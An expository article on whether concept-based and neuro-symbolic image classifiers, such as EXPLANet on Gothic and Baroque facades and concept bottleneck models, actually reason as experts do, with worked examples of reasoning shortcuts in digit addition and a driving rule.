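# Whether a neural classifier can be made to reason as experts do, and why its architecture does not guarantee it

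## What it means for a classifier to reason as an expert does

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into a fixed set of classes. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Some of these classifiers follow a human expert's procedure, first identifying the telling features of the input and then choosing a class from those features. Their builders hope that the network will reason as the expert does, so that the expert can check and correct the grounds for its decisions. But a network can have the right stages and give the right answers without reasoning as the expert does.

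During training, a program feeds the network many examples with known labels, measures how far each output is from the label (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test images held back from training. In the plain version of this method, the loss depends only on how well the output matches the label, so the network can lower it by using any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, whether or not an expert would accept that pattern as a reason.

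Classifiers often fail to reason as experts do. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simple ones, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark. The test images often contain the same accidental cues as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the classifier is used on images from another source.

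Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a public set of 9,963 photographs. On horse pictures, a neural network responded mainly to the horse and rider. An older kind of model, a Fisher-vector classifier, responded mainly to a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, that model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network, however, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders. Medical data can be worse. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes published models trained on X-rays whose negative cases all came from one source and positive cases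 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

### Which expert reasoning is at issue

An art historian who sees a photograph of a building's front may call it Gothic because it has pointed arches, whose two sides meet at an angle, ogee arches, whose sides bend in an S-curve up to the tip, or trefoil arches, which have three lobes. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) presents EXPLANet, a classifier that works in the same order, from elements to style, and tests it on this task. The data, the MonuMAI collection, contains 1,092 photographs of facades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art experts marked 4,583 architectural elements of fourteen kinds in them, including 322 pointed, 154 ogee and 47 trefoil arches. An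 accompanying list links each kind of element to the one or two styles it is typical of, and only those three arches are linked to Gothic.

Experts convey what they know through lists of typical parts, rules ("stop if there is a red light"), guidelines for grading a disease, and regions marked on images. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways engineers build such knowledge into a network, including logical rules, graphs of relations, extra terms in the loss, and prior assumptions about the weights. The form matters because each one covers only part of the procedure. A box drawn around an ogee arch shows how the arch looks, but not that it indicates Gothic. That link is in the MonuMAI list, which doesn't describe the arch's appearance.

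A network can match, or fail to match, the procedure that an expert would write down and defend to a colleague, but what happens in the expert's head may be quite different. In an experiment described in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds, too short for any deliberate search. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists can also tell normal from abnormal mammograms at better than chance after half a second, while untrained viewers stay at chance even without a time limit. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) repeats the observation that people are used to justifying their decisions afterwards without fully knowing how they reached them. The historian too may see "Gothic" before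 she has picked out a single arch.

### Concepts and the two stages

A concept is a named property of the input, such as "pointed arch", that a person can understand and that the model predicts as a step towards its answer. The concept extractor turns the photograph into concept values, typically one number per concept, with 0 meaning absent and 1 meaning present. The inference layer turns these values into a style. It may be a small network with its own learned weights, or a fixed rule such as "Gothic if there is a pointed, ogee or trefoil arch". The extractor *g* maps a photograph *x* to concept values *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and the inference layer *f* maps those values to a style *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

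If the training data contain only style labels, nothing in them ties a particular value to a particular kind of arch. In concept supervision, developers create that tie by training the extractor on examples labelled with their true concept values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* for knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and for bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They reported task accuracy, which measures the final label, separately from concept accuracy, which measures the predicted concept values.

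Supervision is only as good as the concept labels, though. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species on each attribute. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled all crows as having black wings. The correct label for a crow is therefore "black wings" even when its wings are not visible.

An intervention replaces a concept value inside the model with another, usually the true one, and the inference layer then recomputes the label. If the extractor has missed a trefoil arch behind some ivy, the historian can change the 0 to a 1 and see whether the label changes to Gothic. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the value in the model, not the thing in reality. The historian therefore learns how the label depends on the value, but not what would happen to the building's style if a mason removed the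 arch.

### Three conditions for alignment

A classifier is aligned with expert knowledge when it meets three conditions: correct grounding, no other route, and correct use. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, even if every training label is correct. Three invented classifiers, which only have to separate Gothic facades from the rest, illustrate this. In their training photographs, every Gothic facade has at least one of the three Gothic arches and none of the other eleven elements, and every other facade has at least one of those eleven and no Gothic arch.

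**Correct grounding** means that each concept value is on when, and only when, the concept it names is present. Suppose a classifier's "ogee arch" value comes on for trefoil arches and its "trefoil arch" value comes on for ogee arches. Its inference layer applies the historian's rule, which treats the three arches alike, so the swap never changes a label, in training or anywhere else. But the swap can mislead people who use the values. The classifier may record that it called a chapel Gothic because of an arch the chapel does not have, and a curator who uses the extractor to search an archive for ogee arches will get trefoils.

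*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "intended semantics" more loosely, so the swap need not count as an error. The learned concepts may be the true ones in a different order, or with on and off reversed, provided that the inference layer undoes the change. This suits the paper's setting, where the concepts start without names and users work out after training which is which, but a historian who has named the concepts beforehand needs the stricter condition.

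**No other route** means that nothing about the image reaches the label except what the concepts are supposed to convey, here the presence or absence of the named elements. A classifier could have faultless detectors and weigh the arches as the historian does, but also have an extra connection that feeds the colour of the stone directly into the Gothic score. If every Gothic facade in the training set is grey and no other facade is, this connection raises the score exactly where the arches already raise it. If it is strong enough to outweigh the arches, the classifier will mislabel a Gothic facade in red sandstone, and no training image would have revealed the problem.

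*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for task-relevant information to influence predictions. They also undermine interventions because, as Koh and colleagues note, nobody can change one concept in isolation while the image still affects the label through the other path. Other information about the image can also reach the label through the concept values themselves, a fault known as leakage. For example, values of 0.93 and 0.71 may both mean that an arch is present, while the difference between them can encode the stone colour.

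**Correct use** means that the inference layer weighs the concepts for and against each label as the expert would. Here the invented classifier detects all fourteen elements correctly and decides from them alone, but it gives the three Gothic arches no weight and labels a facade "Gothic" whenever the other eleven elements are absent. This would work rather well on real data, since the MonuMAI elements are supposed to be almost absent from facades of other styles, but it would also label a bare warehouse wall Gothic. An intervention reveals the fault, because switching off the pointed arch in a cathedral's concept values does not change the label.

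This failure has been observed in experiments. Bortolotti and colleagues describe models that have the right concepts but the wrong inference layer, often because a bias toward simplicity led the layer to learn a much simpler function than the intended one. The simpler function worked well enough on the training data but was wrong beyond it.

### Accuracy, rule compliance and plausibility

All three invented classifiers have perfect accuracy in training, and the one with the swapped arches would keep it wherever the historian's rule is right, so accuracy does not show whether a classifier reasons as the historian does. Concept accuracy is a better test because it measures grounding, but only on images that someone has labelled. Koh and colleagues themselves warn that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. A perfectly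 aligned classifier can also be inaccurate. It will mislabel a Gothic church if rebuilding has removed every pointed, ogee and trefoil arch, because the historian's list does not cover that case.

A classifier can obey the expert's rules without its concepts meaning what the expert's do. A neuro-symbolic predictor uses given logical rules instead of a learned inference layer, and some designs guarantee that the label never contradicts the predicted concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this validity and distinguish it from grounding. The rules relate concept names to labels but don't determine which image features activate each concept, so the classifier with the swapped arches complies with the historian's rule on every photograph. Researchers in the field use the term "reasoning shortcut" for correct, rule-compliant labels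 that rest on wrongly grounded concepts. Marconato and colleagues expect people to overlook the difference between validity and grounding because in ordinary logic programming the names and meanings of symbols match by construction.

An explanation that looks right to an expert is perhaps even easier to mistake for alignment. Many explanation methods produce a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image estimated to have contributed most to the output. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) counts a heatmap for pneumonia as plausible if it highlights areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. *Faithful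 Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that in medical scans, a heatmap may overlap a tumour merely because of image structure or preprocessing.

A heatmap can look plausible and still be a poor guide to whether a classifier is right, as a large test on chest X-rays shows. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on images from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network, there and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. In one of the networks, the median concentration was 1.55 to 1.67 times the even level for both correct findings and false alarms. At the home hospital, concentration scored 0.484 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance,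 while the network's confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, concentration scored 0.618 and confidence 0.685.

A map counts as plausible if it falls anywhere on the chest, which is a coarse standard, and a network may respond to the right region and still misjudge what is there. The result therefore does not show that these networks rely on bad reasons, but it does mean that a map in the right place gives a radiologist little help in deciding whether to believe the finding it accompanies.

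Verbal explanations can also be plausible without reflecting what the network computed. A program could take the words "because it has pointed arches" from the historian's list and attach them to every facade labelled Gothic. Bennetot and colleagues discuss systems of this type, in which an outside knowledge base supplies the explanation and nothing connects it with the network's computation, so the user learns what the network should have learned rather than what it did learn. As a remedy, the researchers also consider making the final decision depend only on the features that the network detects. The explanation then matches the decision, but it does not cover why the network detected those features.

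## Classifiers built in the order of an expert's steps

EXPLANet consists of a network that finds architectural elements in a photograph and a much smaller network that predicts the style from them. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues modelled this order on how people recognise an aeroplane. People pick out the wings and the tail, then infer what the object is from the combination of parts and the importance of each. Neither network uses the historians' list of typical elements in its computation.

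### From photograph to style

Members of the public took most of the MonuMAI photographs, using a smartphone app from the University of Granada. The collection has 354 Baroque facades and between 238 and 253 of each other style. The number of examples varies much more between architectural elements. Art experts marked 898 lintelled doorways, which have a flat beam across the top, but only 47 trefoil arches. Lintelled doorways, rounded arches and portholes (small round windows) make up 43% of all marked elements, but they are typical of both Renaissance and Baroque, so they do not separate the two styles.

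The researchers turned the historians' list into an expert knowledge graph, written as a table with a row for each of the four styles and a column for each of the fourteen elements. An entry is +1 if the element is typical of the style (17 entries) and −1 if it is not (39 entries). The −1 entries go beyond the historians' list, because a historian who names the typical elements of Gothic has not claimed that a rounded arch is evidence against it, let alone that all eleven other elements are equally strong evidence against it.

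EXPLANet's concept extractor is an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things and names them. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried two existing detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and trained each on the boxes that the art experts had drawn. For every box it proposes, the detector outputs fourteen probabilities, one per element. The Faster R-CNN version keeps only the largest of them and sets the rest to zero, while the RetinaNet version keeps them all. The program then adds up the probabilities over all *M* boxes:

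*v* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_M

The result, *v*, is a list of fourteen numbers, each combining a count with a confidence. For one facade in the paper, the entry for rounded arches is 1.35, the one for trefoil arches is 0.2, and the rest are 0. The 1.35 could come from two arches, detected with confidence 0.9 and 0.45, or from a longer row of arches detected with lower confidence. The researchers say intermediate values are hard to interpret.

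The inference layer takes these fourteen numbers, passes them through eleven intermediate units and outputs a score for each style. It has about two hundred weights, few enough to print on a page. Its training began after the detector's had finished, and used only *v* and the style label of each training photograph.

### What the accuracy figures show

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compared EXPLANet with ResNet-101, a standard network that goes straight from pixels to label, with MonuNet, a compact network made for phones, and with a fixed rule that applies the expert graph to the detector's output. They repeated part of the comparison on PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday photographs with marked parts. These are the percentages of correct labels:

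| Classifier | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | 90.4 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| MonuNet | 83.1 | – |
| Fixed rule from the expert graph | 54.8 | – |

On the facades, both versions of EXPLANet did better than ResNet-101, but not by many photographs. The test set was a fifth of the collection, or about 218 images. The version with Faster R-CNN classified about four more of them correctly than ResNet-101 did, and the version with RetinaNet about twelve more.

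The fixed rule's result says more about expert reasoning. The rule starts from the same *v* and gives style *k* the score

score(*k*) = Σⱼ ½(1 + KGₖⱼ) · vⱼ

where KGₖⱼ is the graph's entry for style *k* and element *j*. The factor ½(1 + KGₖⱼ) is 1 for a typical element and 0 for any other. The score is therefore the summed confidence of the style's typical elements, and the style with the highest score wins. It is tempting to blame the poor result on the lost minus signs, since a horseshoe arch no longer counts against Gothic. But restoring them would not change a single answer. With +1 and −1 as the factors, each style's score becomes twice its old score minus the sum of all fourteen entries of *v*. That sum is the same for every style, so the same style still wins.

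The graph gives every element the same weight, which can produce the wrong style label. Suppose a Gothic church has one pointed arch, and later builders added a lintelled doorway and two rounded arches. If the detector finds all four with full confidence, Gothic scores 1, while Renaissance and Baroque score 3 each. If a facade shows only doorways, rounded arches and portholes, Renaissance and Baroque tie, and the graph has no way to break the tie.

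EXPLANet's inference layer scores 32 percentage points higher on the same Faster R-CNN output, so it must be combining the elements in ways that the graph does not determine. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of monuments defined by a single element, such as a broken pediment (a gable with a gap in it), which the system learns to weight more heavily than the others. A historian would probably agree that a broken pediment is more informative than a doorway, but somebody would have to ask her, because her list records only which elements are typical, not how much each one counts. The network may also have learned something she would reject, such as a bias towards Baroque because it is the most common style in the collection. Neither the accuracy nor the graph distinguishes what she would accept from what she would reject.

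The ranking reverses on PASCAL-Part, where EXPLANet does worse than ResNet-101. The version in this experiment has 1,448 images of 20 kinds of object, with 44 kinds of part. Cars and buses have the same seven parts in it, and sheep and cows the same nine. For sofas, chairs, boats and dining tables, the only "part" is the whole object. Even a complete list of parts cannot distinguish a car from a bus, whereas ResNet-101 can use the shape of the vehicle. The researchers attribute most of EXPLANet's deficit to the part labels, which leave out valuable information in the image. They also suspect that differences in the detectors' earlier training explain why RetinaNet, the better detector on facades, did worse here. Whether finding the parts first helps therefore depends on whether the chosen parts distinguish the objects.

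### A readable inference layer

*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022), a successor to EXPLANet, replaced the eleven-unit network in the inference layer with logistic regression, which has one weight for each pairing of an element with a style. It adds up the weights of the elements that are present and picks the style with the highest total. Its input is also simpler, a list of 0s and 1s marking which elements are present, so one pointed arch on a facade is encoded the same way as nine.

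The researchers trained this layer on the art experts' annotations rather than on a detector's output. Given the true elements, it classified the style correctly in 97.65% of cases. Knowing which elements are present is therefore nearly enough to determine the style, which confirms that the fixed rule fails because of how it combines the elements, not because they carry too little information. For new photographs, a separately trained network labels each pixel as part of an element or as background, and a program lists the elements that occur. The whole classifier is correct in 94.04% of cases.

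Because the weights are readable, anyone can compare them with the expert graph. An element has a positive weight for a style exactly where the historians' graph links the two. But the historians did not supply the sizes of the weights, and these can decide many cases. Rounded arches have a weight of 0.13 for Baroque and 0.01 for Renaissance, lintelled doorways 0.07 and 0.01, and portholes 0.10 and 0.04. Bennetot and colleagues point out that a facade on which the detector finds only these three elements will be classified as Baroque, although by the expert graph it could just as well be Renaissance. The triangular pediment, which the historians link only to Renaissance, has no weight larger than 0.03 in either direction, and the researchers call it almost useless for the prediction.

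Making the inference layer readable does not make the extractor readable. Bennetot and colleagues state that their system cannot explain why it detected an element. In one of their examples, the detector wrongly detects elements that are not on the facade. The system then misclassifies the style, and its explanation lists those elements as the reasons.

*Greybox XAI* also reports results that remove EXPLANet's lead in accuracy. In the 2022 experiments, ResNet-101 reached 95.69% on MonuMAI, up from 84.9% the year before and above EXPLANet's 90.4%. The paper describes a somewhat different collection, with about 1,500 images and fifteen kinds of element, so the increase may come from the data as well as from better training. On PASCAL-Part, ResNet-101 scored 90.12% and the Greybox classifier 88.30%. The Greybox classifier, which finds the elements first, was also a little under two points behind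 ResNet-101 on MonuMAI.

### What a concept bottleneck enforces

EXPLANet needs a box around every element, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs only labels for which concepts apply to each image. Classifiers of this kind existed for faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained straight from image to label soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 with a simple method that works on almost any network. They narrow one layer to *k* units, one for each concept, and add a term to the loss that falls as each unit gets closer to its concept label.

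They tested three ways of training the result. In independent training, the inference layer learns from the true concept labels, as in *Greybox XAI*. In sequential training, it learns from the values that a finished extractor outputs, as in EXPLANet. In joint training, both parts learn together from a combined loss,

label loss + λ · concept loss

where a small λ lets the label loss reshape the concept values. On photographs of 200 bird species, the independent model mislabelled 24.0% of the test images, the sequential one 24.3% and the joint one 19.9%, while a standard network mislabelled 17.5%. On the knee X-rays, the independent model was about as accurate as a standard network, and the other two were slightly better.

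The joint model did better on birds, but joint training puts the human meaning of the concepts at risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) rates independent training as the best at preserving that meaning, although the inference layer then has to work with noisier values than it learned from. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with λ set to 0.01 and then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the error rose slightly, because the inference layer had come to depend on values that differed from the true ones. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a jointly trained model with a single concept predicted the label far better than the true value of that concept would allow.

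The layout guarantees that two images with the same *k* numbers in the bottleneck get the same label. This rules out a separate connection from the image to the label, such as the one that carried the stone colour to the Gothic score. But it doesn't guarantee that the numbers encode the concepts they are named after.

The design also assumes that once the concepts are known, the image holds no further information about the label (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026, *What's in the Bottle?*). Cars and buses in PASCAL-Part violate this assumption, because the photograph shows a difference between them that the list of parts leaves out. According to Knab and colleagues, the information missing from the concepts may then be lost, which lowers accuracy, or it may leak through the concept values, which makes them harder to interpret.

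Their survey covers more than 100 papers, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images, and most of the models use continuous concept values and a linear inference layer. The biggest change since 2020 is in the source of the concepts. In many recent models, no expert supplies them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a language model proposes the list of concepts and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, provides the values to train on. Those scores may not match what is in the picture. A diagram of such a model looks just like a diagram of the knee X-ray model, whose concepts radiologists chose and graded, but there may be no expert whose reasoning it could follow.

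### What fixed rules enforce

If nobody knows whether a learned inference layer weighs the concepts as the expert would, one remedy is to write the layer down instead of learning it. Neuro-symbolic predictors do this with logical rules. Marconato and colleagues explain them with a driving task in which the car must stop if, and only if, there is a pedestrian or a red light. The extractor turns a dashcam image into probabilities, for example 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A probabilistic predictor such as DeepProbLog then considers every combination of concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to each label. Where the rules give every combination exactly one label, as they do here, the calculation is

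*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), over all combinations *c* for which the rules give label *y*

The car can go only if there is no red light and no pedestrian. If the probability of a red light is 0.9, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.2, and the two are independent, then the probability of "go" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Training can change the 0.9 and the 0.2, but not how the probability of "stop" is calculated from them.

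Abductive learning also applies the rules to new images. During training, it works backwards from the correct label to find the concept values that would produce it and are closest to the predicted ones, then uses them as targets for the extractor. Other designs in this family are less strict. The semantic loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty. Afterwards a network outputs the label directly, so the label for a new image may contradict the concepts. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth and apply the rules to new images, but Marconato and colleagues note that they can still produce inconsistent labels.

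The strict designs guarantee correct use by construction, but only if their rules are the ones the expert would apply. In MonuMAI, for example, the sum over typical elements is also a fixed inference layer taken from expert knowledge, yet it mislabels 45% of the facades. The historians would have to decide, among other things, what to conclude from a doorway and a rounded arch alone before anyone could replace the sum with adequate logical rules.

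Even perfect rules do not determine which concepts the extractor learns. Because labelling concepts is expensive, developers usually train these predictors only on the final labels. Marconato and colleagues stress that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture is not enough to avoid reasoning shortcuts.

### The argument from structure

One might naturally infer from these designs that the network reasons as an expert does. An expert first identifies the telling features and then combines them into a judgement, and the network has a stage for each step.

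The premise about the expert is a roughly accurate account of what a historian would write down, but it leaves out some things she would mention, such as where the elements are. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues considered adding spatial knowledge, such as that an arch is probably higher up than a column, but did not do so because it required further expertise from architects.

EXPLANet's code confirms only part of the premise about the network. It shows that the network computes fourteen numbers and that the photograph affects the predicted style only through them. It doesn't show that the first stage identifies anything, because that depends on the weights, which the architecture does not determine. The premise therefore already assumes correct grounding.

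"Combining them" also assumes that the network uses only the elements, as the historian does. But *v* also contains the detector's confidence, which may carry other information about the photograph, so the argument needs the condition of no other route. It needs the condition of correct use as well, because it concludes that the network reasons *as the expert does*, not merely that it combines the elements somehow. The fixed rule and EXPLANet's learned layer combine the same fourteen numbers and often disagree, so at least one of them does not combine the numbers as a historian would.

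Adding all three conditions as premises makes the argument valid. But together those conditions are what alignment means, so the argument no longer depends on the stages.

EXPLANet's detector learned from thousands of boxes drawn by art experts, which is a much better reason than its architecture to expect correct grounding. The architecture would be the same if both networks had been trained only on style labels. The boxes don't guarantee success either, since the two detectors scored 42.5 and 49.5 out of 100 for naming and locating elements, although the measure also penalises misplaced boxes, which matter little for identifying the style.

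The layout is still useful because, as Knab and colleagues note, it lets a user inspect and correct the concept values, and it helps an engineer find out whether a wrong label came from missing a concept or from combining the concepts badly. An ordinary network such as ResNet-101 does not offer these ways of investigating whether it reasons as the expert does.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues designed EXPLANet to make it easier to reproduce an expert's thought process, but they say that the architecture alone "does not control for expert knowledge alignment". Their method therefore also compares each element's attribution with the expert graph and adds a training penalty where the two disagree.

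## Why correct answers do not fix what the concepts mean

EXPLANet's detector learned from boxes that art experts had drawn, but neuro-symbolic predictors usually learn from only the rules and the final labels. Their developers hope that this training will also teach the correct concepts, because an extractor that reads every concept correctly will get every label right. However, a predictor can also get the labels right when its concepts are wrongly grounded, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

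### Adding digits and stopping a car

The usual test case is the addition of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of pictures, the label is the sum of the two digits, and the inference layer contains the rule of addition, but the network gets no labels for the individual digits. Marconato and colleagues work through a tiny version with two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The extractor reads each picture separately. If it reads all four digits correctly, both sums are correct. Both sums are also correct if it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

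The two training labels require only that the values for 4 and 5 add up to 9 and that the values for 3 and 2 add up to 5. With values from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to make 9 and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the training data, and 59 of them are wrong. The loss is equally low for all 60. A wrong reading causes errors only on other pairs. For example, given a 4 and a 2, the faulty extractor above reads 3 and 4, so the predictor answers 7 instead of 6.

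A better training set would help here. A pair of 5s labeled 10 forces the extractor to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. A 5 and a 3 labeled 8 then force it to read the other two digits correctly.

No training set of this kind would help in the driving task, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike: either one means stop. An extractor that takes every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian therefore produces the correct action in every possible scene. The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the extractor with another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, provided that no pedestrian is on the road:

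| What is on the road | What the swapped extractor reports | Everyday rule | Ambulance rule, applied to the report | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop | **go** | stop |
| Both | Both | stop | stop | stop |

An ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian, even though its rule is correct and its concept extractor always led to correct answers on its previous task.

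### Why more data does not settle it

A concept vector lists the values of all the concepts, such as (1, 0) for "pedestrian, no red light". Marconato and colleagues prove that if the rules assign the same label to several concept vectors, then the correct extractor is not the only one that fits the labels perfectly, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. In statistical terms, the extractor is not identifiable from the labels.

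Training compares only the predicted labels with the true ones, so a predictor reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when its labels are as good as those of the correct extractor and rules on every input. The rules can give two concept vectors the same label, as they do with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean "stop". An extractor that matches the correct one except that it outputs (0, 1) whenever the truth is (1, 0) therefore produces the same labels and has the same loss. Adding a million photographs makes no difference, because both extractors lead to the right label for each one.

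This argument holds however a predictor applies its rules. The designs differ when the extractor's concept predictions are uncertain, but when those predictions are certain, every design gives the label that logic requires. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the designs share the same deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor always replaces a given concept vector with the same other vector. The degrees of truth in Logic Tensor Networks do not prevent these shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that softening the rules usually preserves the solutions that were already optimal, including the unintended ones.

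### Counting the readings that fit

A remapping α describes what an extractor does to the concepts: if the true concept vector is *c*, the extractor outputs α(*c*). The correct extractor leaves every vector as it is. With *f* as the inference layer, a remapping keeps all the training labels correct when

*f*(α(*c*)) = *f*(*c*), for every concept vector *c* that occurs in the training data

Any other remapping that passes this test is a shortcut. The method of counting them comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), and for the driving task the count can be done by hand. Two binary concepts give four vectors. The vector "no pedestrian, no red light" means go, and the other three mean stop. The go vector must map to itself because no other vector means go. Each of the three stop vectors can map to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings. One is the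 intended reading and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swap and a remapping in which the extractor reports a red light whatever the hazard is.

In general, if the training data contain every combination and nothing restricts the extractor, a label that *M* concept vectors share multiplies the count by *M* to the power *M*. If the driving extractor also reports green lights, which the stopping rule ignores, two vectors mean go and six mean stop, and the count rises to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. Under the historian's rule, seven of the eight combinations of pointed, ogee and trefoil arches mean Gothic, so 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings keep every label correct, including the one that exchanges ogee and trefoil arches.

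Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped can miss some shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small counterexample. Three kinds of picture stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one step after the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one step does not, so the network may read 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0.

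Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong reading that fits shows that a task has shortcuts. To show that it has none, a program must rule out every such reading, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. But the check needs only the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data, so developers can run it before training.

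He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, arrive at a similar criterion from learning theory. They treat the rules and labels as constraints on what the concepts could be, and prove that a task is learnable if and only if the constraints have a single solution. If there are several solutions, the concept error that remains after unlimited training depends on how much they differ. Some concepts may therefore be determined by the rules and labels even when others are not. In the driving task, for example, all 27 readings agree about a road with neither hazard.

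### How wrong the concepts can be

The existence of a shortcut doesn't tell us how bad it is. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, approach this through a quantity called knowledge complexity, which measures how much the rules let one infer about the concepts from the label. For each label, count the concept vectors that the rules exclude, then average over the labels in proportion to how often they occur:

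knowledge complexity = Σ *p*(*y*) · (number of concept vectors excluded by label *y*), over all labels *y*

In the two-concept driving task, "go" excludes three of the four concept vectors and "stop" excludes only one. If half the photographs are labeled "go", the knowledge complexity is ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2. The highest possible value is 3, one less than the number of vectors, and a task reaches it only if every label excludes all but one vector.

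Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the value falls short of this maximum, an extractor can have a label risk of zero and an arbitrarily large concept risk. Risk is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. In the driving task, suppose that whenever there is a pedestrian and no red light, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.01 to the true vector and 0.99 to "red light only". Both vectors mean stop, so the probability of "stop" is 1. The label risk for such a scene is therefore zero, but the concept risk is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Lowering the true vector's probability to 0.000001 raises the concept risk to about 13.8, and still lower probabilities raise it without limit.

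The infinite risk in this theorem is less serious than it sounds, because on a logarithmic scale one kind of confident, recurring mistake is enough to make a model's risk infinite. The theorem also establishes only that a bad extractor exists, not that training will find it. But the experiments are in line with the theorem. Yang and colleagues report that shortcut risk fell as the knowledge base became more complex, both for abductive learning and for other neuro-symbolic methods.

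A developer could choose a task with maximum complexity, but its labels would be concept annotations in encoded form. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two binary concepts and the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂. The four concept vectors produce the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label determines both concepts. Anyone who can provide such labels could label the concepts directly. Ordinary labels carry much less information. The fourteen MonuMAI elements can be present or absent in 16,384 combinations, and there are four styles. Even if the combinations were spread evenly, each style would cover 4,096 of them.

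### When the inference layer is learned too

A fixed rule at least prevents the extractor from confusing a clear road with a hazard. A learned inference layer removes this constraint because it can adapt to almost anything the extractor does. If the extractor turns on "pedestrian" for clear roads and nothing else, the layer can learn to output "go" whenever "pedestrian" is on.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti and colleagues extend the theory to this case. They count pairs, each consisting of a remapping and an inference layer, and call the faulty ones joint reasoning shortcuts. In the driving task, an inference layer assigns "go" or "stop" to each of the four concept vectors. If it assigns "stop" to *s* of them, the extractor has 4 − *s* choices for the clear road and *s*³ for the three hazard scenes combined. Summing over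 all sixteen possible layers gives 216 pairs that keep every label correct, compared with 27 when the rule is fixed.

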